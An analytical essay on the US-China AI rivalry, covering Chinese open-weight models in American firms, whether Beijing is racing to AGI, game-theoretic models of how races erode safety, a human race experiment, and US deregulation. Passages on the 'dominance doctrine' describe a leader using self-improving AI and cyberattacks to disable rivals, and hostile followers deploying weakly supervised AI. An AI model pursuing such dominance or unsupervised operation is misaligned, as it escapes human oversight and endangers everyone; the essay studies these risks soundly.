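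Closed models also have a feedback loop, because revenue from customers finances more chips. Chan told Congress that charging for access had made American developers far more successful commercially. Alibaba's earnings, by contrast, fell in the quarter it reported in August 2026 as it invested heavily in AI, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

People also disagree about whether open release is a state strategy or a business decision. Beijing's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and later plans did too. But Epoch AI counted only 32 Chinese open models in 2022, compared with 337 by 2025. The boom came five years after the policy, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT and had Meta's Llama as an example. State encouragement probably helped, but the companies also had commercial reasons.

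### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published an investigation, "Beijing's AI Playbook" (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). The committees found that American companies of all sizes were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They examined three companies, which they called "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of them, Airbnb, runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and its customer-support assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

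Nobody knows how common this is. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run a model themselves and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could be too high or too low. Luong cites a venture capitalist's rough guess that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

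American models cost much more than Chinese ones, though the gap depends on which models are compared. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and China's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20, and the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index.

The chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They believe Beijing wants the same kind of dependence in AI. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. In July, Beijing was also considering restricting foreign access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington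 think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that he too sees a state-backed attempt to eliminate competition.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it sounds. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing cuts off access to the next one. Changing models can take months of work, but it doesn't require replacing physical equipment. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which makes Grok, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor has a ready alternative. Uren finds the chairmen vague about security and worries more that American developers can't compete on price. Both Uren and the chairmen want the United States to build good open-weight models of its own.

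These American users also should not count towards China's side of a diffusion contest, because by Ding's reasoning, an American company that uses Qwen to answer its customers raises American productivity. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer anything. China may gain some bargaining power and influence over technical standards, but not the growth that Ding thinks decides the rivalry.

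### What a short lead might buy

Ding's historical cases all involve technologies, such as electric motors, that could not improve themselves, whereas AI may soon do most of the work of designing better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever builds such AI first could gain overwhelming power. Its supporters expect research to speed up enormously once human researchers no longer limit its pace, so that a lead of a few months would grow until no rival could close it.

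At the recent American pace, a six-month lead amounts to about seven points on Epoch AI's index. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would be about 70 points, or three and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

But faster progress alone would not make the lead permanent. If the follower automated its own research six months later and then moved at the same speed, it would still be only six months behind. The lag grows only if the leader covers the same ground faster. If the leader takes a year over some stretch of progress and the follower, with fewer chips, takes two, the lag grows from six months to 18. Automated researchers run on chips, so the American advantage in compute could matter more at that stage than it does now. Theft and imitation would tend to narrow the lag. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,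 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

In cyber operations, a lead would let a country find software flaws before its rival, then repair its own systems, break into the rival's, or both. In the extreme case that Amadori and colleagues describe, a cyberattack disables the rival's ability to retaliate.

A recent case suggests that such a lead lasts about five months. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The committees' chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in this field, but five months is not very different from six,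 and either is long enough to fix many flaws. A spy who gets into a network during that time may also remain there after the lead is gone.

Military planners hope to use AI to turn sensor data into targets and plans faster than an opponent can react. Some analysts think advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that nuclear deterrence fails. Amadori and colleagues also list drone swarms and "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Rendall and colleagues warn that faster warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

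A short lead is therefore most valuable where software alone is enough. A new hacking tool can be used within hours. Interceptors and submarine sensors take years to build, and armed forces have to learn how to use them, so a rival six months behind in AI may well catch up before they are ready. The dominance doctrine depends on AI speeding up construction and procurement as well as research, while Ding's view depends on those parts of the economy staying slow. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of this work AI will be able to do itself.

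### What Beijing says it wants

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they are more interested in other races, to make models efficient, get people to adopt them and build AI into physical products.

China's cabinet, the State Council, launched the country's main AI policy, AI Plus, in August 2025. The policy is meant to bring AI into science, industry, public services and government, with the goal of a "fully AI-powered" society by 2035. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told DW that China was "certainly not" pursuing a strategy of AI dominance. He found that people in San Francisco believed ever more capable models would transform society, while people in Chinese technology hubs were more excited about using the AI they already had.

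Official documents are less clear than these summaries suggest, partly because a key term is hard to translate. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Luong explains that Chinese documents use it for AI with broad abilities, without implying that it matches human intelligence. The draft five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for China to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be read as either an AGI programme or an industrial policy.

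Chan treats robotics as a separate race, and China's spending on it fits the country's strength in manufacturing. But many Chinese researchers see robotics as a different route to AGI, because they think AI must act in the physical world before it can become generally intelligent. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, argues that language models need contact with the physical world to understand how it works.

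Chinese policy has also changed several times. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing tightens its control over technology companies when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. Between 2020 and 2022, when many officials thought China had caught up in AI, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped its affiliate Ant Group from listing its shares. After ChatGPT was released, they softened their rules to help companies catch up. The government's lack of interest in AGI is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to another American breakthrough.

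### A Western fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further than Chan. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. He concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

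There is good evidence that Americans talk about a race more than Chinese officials do. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI plan of 2025 declared that the country was in a race for "global dominance", while Beijing's plan from about the same time called for international cooperation. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. American technology companies also stand to gain from talk of a race, because fear of China helps them argue against regulation.

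An interested party can still be right, though, and diplomatic language is weak evidence of what a government plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also disputing a very specific claim. China could want to match the best American models, and be willing to spend heavily to do so, without planning to use them to rule the world. The argument doesn't depend on dismissing powerful AI either. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

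### Companies that want AGI

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has promised investors that the company will pursue it, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it his company's main goal. These statements may help attract investors and researchers, but the companies' work is consistent with them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba keep building models close to the frontier, which a company interested only in cheap factory software would not need to do.

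The state supports these companies, but its spending is not clearly aimed at AGI. Local governments have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises the use of existing models. The main targets of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund include robots and other physical AI. The government-backed AI fund that invested in DeepSeek supplied only about 2% of the company's first outside funding round. The government could have invested far more if it saw DeepSeek as its Manhattan Project, although the founder also wanted to keep control.

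Even if Beijing isn't racing now, Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could make it start. This would be a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Washington restricts chips because it fears a Chinese lead. Beijing takes the restrictions as a sign that advanced AI is decisive and that the United States means to keep it for itself. Beijing then spends more, which seems to confirm Washington's fear.

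Part of this has already happened with chips. Chan likens China's drive for self-sufficiency after the American controls to the Manhattan Project. Breakthroughs can also change Chinese policy, as ChatGPT did by showing what American companies could do. Another one might do so even if American politicians never mentioned a race.

### Judging intent when chips are scarce

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. This could mean that China isn't racing to AGI, as analysts often infer, or that it wants AGI but can't buy enough chips. A country in the second position would also look for efficient methods and try to make its own chips, as China does. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity, and Chan thinks it reflects both.

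Bayes' rule shows how little low spending can tell us:

odds of racing after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if racing) / P(evidence if not racing)

Suppose a country racing with too few chips has an 80% chance of spending as little as China does, and a country not racing has a 90% chance. Someone who initially put the chance that China was racing at 50% should lower it only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the evidence is about equally likely under both explanations. Spending may soon become even harder to interpret. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, Mint reports.

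Decisions that Beijing could have made differently are more informative. The best example is its treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip. After Washington agreed to allow sales, Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, worth over $50 billion, according to DW. These orders would have increased China's AI compute by roughly 70% or more. Yet in January 2026 Chinese authorities were blocking the chips at customs.

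A government trying to reach AGI within a few years would probably have let the foreign chips in. If a racing government had a 20% chance of blocking them and a government that isn't racing had a 60% chance, the block would lower a 50% starting belief that Beijing is racing to 25%. Beijing may have blocked the chips as a bargaining move, or because it expects a long race in which a domestic chip industry matters more than a quick gain. The Chinese companies' orders show that they wanted much more compute than they had, whether for frontier models or for serving customers.

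China's use of the chips it already has also suggests that its government is not in a hurry to train the largest possible model. The chips are spread among rival companies, and the state has not pooled them for one enormous training run. In the inland regions that offered cheap power, data centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity in 2025. Some of that equipment was probably unsuitable for training large models, but a government in a hurry would have had a strong reason to fix that.

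China's 2017 plan already stressed putting AI into manufacturing, health care and transport, five years before the main chip controls, so the chip shortage cannot have created that preference. The plan is weaker evidence that Beijing considered AGI and decided against it, because, as Singer and Sheehan note, Chinese leaders at the time mostly thought of AI in terms of particular applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition.

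The openness of Chinese developers is weak evidence about whether their government thinks a few months' lead would decide the future. A government that thought so might be expected to keep its best models secret, but a country that is behind gives away little by publishing, because the leader already has something better. If a Chinese model took the lead, whether developers kept publishing would be stronger evidence. An earlier sign that the government held this view would be a decision to pool the country's best chips in a single project, which it could do even during a chip shortage.

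## When does a race lead developers to cut safety?

If a few months' lead could decide the future, a developer has a reason to skip safety work that takes months, such as testing a new system for dangerous abilities before release. This pressure to trade safety for speed, for fear that a competitor will get there first, is usually called race dynamics. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of what makes the pressure stronger or weaker, and in a 2026 experiment people played a simple version of such a race. The models show which conditions make it rational to cut safety, but they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real competition is, because nobody has measured their main quantities for the United States and China.

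### How much safety can a leader afford?

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. No other team finishes, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

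A team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- **It wins and its AI is safe:** 1
- **A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe:** 1 − e
- **Any team causes a disaster:** 0

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants as much safety as possible, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. We can work out its best choice from the follower's options:

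1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − d.
2. By going just below that level, the follower wins and can expect a payoff of about s − d.
3. By letting the leader win, the follower can expect s × (1 − e).
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − d > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader does best with the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower:

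s = min(1, d/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. With a lead of d = 0.3 and enmity of e = 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level below 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it can expect from losing. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.28 from losing. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

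A larger lead and lower enmity both make the leader safer. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, until the leader reaches full safety. For example, a leader with a lead (d) of 0.6 and enmity (e) of 0.6 takes every precaution.

In this model, d is the developer's lead divided by the time full precautions would take. If full precautions take a year, a six-month lead gives d = 0.5, and at maximum enmity the leader takes only half the precautions it should. If they take two months, the same lead gives d = 3, and the leader can take full precautions however hostile the two sides are. Whether the American lead of about six months is long enough therefore depends on how long precautions take. Research that makes safety work faster has the same effect in the model as a longer lead.

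The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous a shortcut is. Real developers disagree, and a team that wrongly thinks a shortcut is harmless will take it even without a rival close behind.

### More competitors

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2.

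| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the best team's lead shrinks. The average gap between first and second is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

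*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which each firm divides a limited budget of money, chips and staff between speed and safety. If the same total budget is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The number of firms includes domestic rivals as well as foreign ones.

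Once enough firms are racing, they keep going even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Even a firm certain to win can then expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −90, because the catastrophe would hit it too, so it does better to stay in if its own participation adds little to the danger.

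This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he is dean, that executives who call for regulation may not be acting purely out of public spirit. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to keep pace with the least careful. One firm can also ease that pressure on its own if it can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry.

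Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but it doesn't always make the outcome more dangerous. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, but in a crowded market the extra resources increase it. Limits on compute could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it.

### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

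Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information tends to increase the danger. In the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team has little reason to skimp on safety, because it may be so far ahead or behind that doing so wouldn't help it win. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a disaster usually requires all the teams to be weak. If every team knows every team's capability, the race is dangerous whenever the top two are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

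Public information about capabilities can be less risky than private information when enmity (e) is low and skill matters little (low µ). With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

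σ(m × (k₁ − k₂)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses to rate language models. They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and almost always at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches min(1, d/e), as in the older model.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins, because a small cut in safety then brings a large increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know how close their rivals are. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little from cutting safety even against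 a close rival, and one that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. When luck hardly matters, learning that the rival is close starts a race to the bottom on safety.

It is unclear how decisive the competition in language models is. The best scores have risen steadily for years, and developers know that more compute usually helps, which suggests that the competition is highly decisive. But a smaller laboratory could be the first to have the idea that leads to the next breakthrough. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could itself make a race more dangerous. Their example was excitement over language models when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has weakened that example, though the general warning still holds.

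The three researchers illustrate the theory with two cases from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. But when the Sputnik satellite publicly demonstrated Soviet progress, the United States sped up its own programme. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and both are better evidence about speed and spending than about safety.

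The basic model counts only the winner's precautions, but the loser may also run dangerous tests or deploy dangerous systems. In an extension that counts both sides' precautions, each side gets less benefit from its own. If both contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its capability, each chooses a safety level up to 45% lower than in the basic model. In another extension, a careful state becomes less careful when its rival is less concerned about a disaster, so one reckless government can lower standards in both countries.

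### Information as a way to respond

In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once, so a team can use information to decide how hard to race but not to reward or punish what its rival does next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

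If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and both firms can keep to a slower pace that safety research can match. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. For example, suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by about 20% a year and that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, so that the slower pace makes profits grow by about 10%. If the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge, both would prefer the slower pace if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year.

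The leader in a pacing equilibrium may pause while the follower catches up. It can do this because the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a follower that is still behind does not add to it.

Secrecy makes this arrangement harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose newest systems stay hidden until release. A longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal systems is important, while Armstrong and colleagues treat knowledge of capabilities mostly as a hazard.

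The two conclusions are compatible. Learning that the rival is close only adds pressure if neither side can react, but if both can, it lets each slow down on condition that the other does. Transparency is therefore most likely to help when the two sides have some understanding of what each will do with what it learns. Public test scores give rivals much of the information that can intensify a race, but they don't cover the unreleased systems that matter most for mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

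### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race between rivals that know each other's capabilities is always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that such a race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, the race lasts many periods. Each state starts with limited knowledge of a technology and may learn more each period. Until it knows how to use the technology safely, it can wait, deploy a version it understands fairly well, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build. The gamble is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

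A follower is dangerous when it is behind but capable enough to win by gambling on safety, and hostile enough to think the risk worth taking. A state that is hopelessly behind has little reason to gamble because it would probably lose anyway, while one that has drawn level can use a version it understands well and still have a good chance of winning. Faced with a dangerous follower, the leader may also take more risk, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In such a race, the danger falls if the follower catches up. But when enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

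The models differ because they give the follower different options. In the older model, the follower influences the leader's choice by threatening to overtake, but never launches a system itself. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can deploy an inferior system at once and, with luck, win. Which model fits AI better depends largely on whether a country six months behind could gain a decisive advantage by using a weaker system recklessly, for instance by letting it conduct cyberattacks or AI research with little supervision. If only the most capable system can bring such an advantage, the older model is the better guide, and a larger lead is safer. Otherwise, a larger lead could make a hostile follower more desperate.

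Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states avoid deploying it. If research cuts that risk to 16%, both always deploy it. With their parameters, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4% before the improvement and 17% after it. A much larger improvement would still help, because the technology would then be fairly safe even if states used it freely. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be taking the risk already, so safety research is less likely to backfire.

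Their results describe the safest stable outcome the two states could reach, but rivals may end up with a less safe one. Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model, which is consistent with the results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The case for reducing enmity is therefore stronger than the case for widening or narrowing the gap, which depends on untested assumptions.

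### When the careless team bears the risk

A disaster in these models harms everyone, but *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, considers risks that fall only on the careless team, such as a failed product. Teams race to complete a set number of steps. A careful team pays for precautions and advances one step per round, while a careless team saves that money and moves faster. If the careless team wins, it may suffer a setback, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which restates the game, explains that teams also earn money during the race from a market they share in proportion to their speed.

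A simple case shows when this leads to a bad outcome. Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, and a team that always skips precautions loses its winnings with probability p. Two careful teams can each expect half the prize. Two careless teams can each expect half the prize times 1 − p, but they finish in two-thirds of the time, so they do better per round than careful teams if p is below 33%.

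When p is above 33%, both teams would be better off if both were careful. But a careful team gets nothing against a careless one, so a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless does better by being careless until p reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, two rational teams can therefore end up careless even though both would prefer a careful race. Below 33%, a rule that forced both teams to slow down would leave them worse off, though it might still be justified if their shortcuts also harmed outsiders.

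### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a game. They analysed data from 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company competing with one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

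The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback did not affect the other player.

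The two researchers had registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected unsafe play to be less common with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and choices in a separate gambling task to predict how people would play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. The 10% group, added later, did so 64% of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

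The rules of the race, rather than a disregard for danger, may explain the players' choices. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Play | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 points | 27 points | 7 points |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |

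A single unsafe move could beat a careful rival and win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk heavily penalized constant recklessness but hardly changed the reward for a small shortcut. We can therefore learn little from this result about how people respond when every shortcut is dangerous.

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, the opponent's unsafe move raised the odds by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance of unsafe play into about 65%. In simpler versions of the analysis, the odds more than doubled. With the method registered in advance, they rose by about a third, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The direction was the same each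 time, so the finding is reasonably convincing for an exploratory one.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker, even though it comes first in the paper's title. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, the pattern was reversed in the estimates, and those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

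A player's position is also hard to separate from both players' past behaviour. Every safe move was worth the same, so a player could fall behind only by choosing unsafe development less often than the opponent. A player who switches to unsafe development after falling behind may be afraid of losing, or may be responding to the opponent's earlier unsafe moves.

The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. AI systems may not be good stand-ins for people in such studies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did.

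### From private to shared risk

A catastrophic AI accident might harm both the United States and China, whichever of them caused it, so neither could protect itself just by being careful. This could make caution less attractive than it was in the experiment, where careful players could protect themselves from setbacks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to an extreme. In ordinary investment theory, the risk of an expensive, irreversible mistake is a reason to wait. But suppose a rival is certain to launch a system next month that has a 20% chance of destroying both countries. If launching an equally dangerous system today would prevent the rival's launch, the risk stays at 20% and the country that launches first gets the benefits. The shared catastrophe, however severe, then has no effect on the choice between launching first and launching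 second.

This argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If the rival would wait as long as the other side did, launching creates a risk that neither country had to face, which is why Fudenberg and Koh find that a large shared risk leads to restraint. A shared danger can therefore lead each side to rush or to hold back, depending on what it expects the other to do.

Stafford and colleagues compare the two kinds of risk using a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. In that version, states no longer have a reason to act early just to prevent a rival's accident. The other main results hold, including the danger from a hostile and capable follower, because the reward for winning still tempts states to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also separates the desire to win from a developer's disregard for the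 harm its risks do to others. The experiment included the desire to win but not the shared harm.

The finding most likely to carry over to states is that people tend to answer a rival's shortcut with one of their own. A government that did the same could end up taking risks it would not have chosen alone, and shared harm would make the result worse for both countries. But we can't infer from the experiment how much danger a government would accept. Its participants were strangers playing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, with no way to negotiate. Governments can talk, spy on each other and verify some of what they are told, and they have far more to lose. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be a closer test, especially if some pairs could make agreements and check that they were kept.

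## Has the rivalry lowered safety in practice?

Players in the race experiment tended to take shortcuts after a rival did. To find out whether the real rivalry has had the same effect, we need to know whether anyone's precautions weakened, and whether they would have stayed stronger without Chinese competition. The second question is much harder to answer, because American companies also race each other and many politicians would oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry.

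### The China argument in Washington

American politicians and companies often argue that safety rules would hand the lead to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America should beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

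The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but it never became law. In December, President Trump signed an order to weaken state rules, arguing that global AI dominance required companies to be free of "cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026).

These examples show how common the argument is, but companies have reason to use it whether or not they believe it. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. China is also unlikely to have triggered some decisions, given their timing. Trump repealed much of Joe Biden's AI policy within hours of returning to office in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, a week before it alarmed investors, so R1 can't have prompted the repeal.

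The best evidence that the argument changed a decision comes from May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and the White House had drafted an order under which the government could examine frontier models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the order in *AI Governance by Phone Call* as about as mild as it could be. Participation was voluntary, and the text ruled out any licensing requirement.

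The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China get ahead.

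O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed a version of the order less than two weeks later. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, whereas Frazier and Rozenshtein had described a 90-day window in the draft. The China argument may therefore have cut the review time by two-thirds, though one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Domestic competition was also a problem for the draft, because a company that submitted its model for review would release it later than an American rival that didn't.

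Sacks kept making the case, saying a week after the signing that the American lead was so short that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. After Kimi K3's strong showing in July, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for federal approval of new models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with a proposal Anthropic made five weeks earlier to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

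Kimi K3's success was poor evidence for his claim. Nearly all the rules he objected to were recent or only proposed, so they had hardly had time to slow American developers. The best American models were also still ahead overall.

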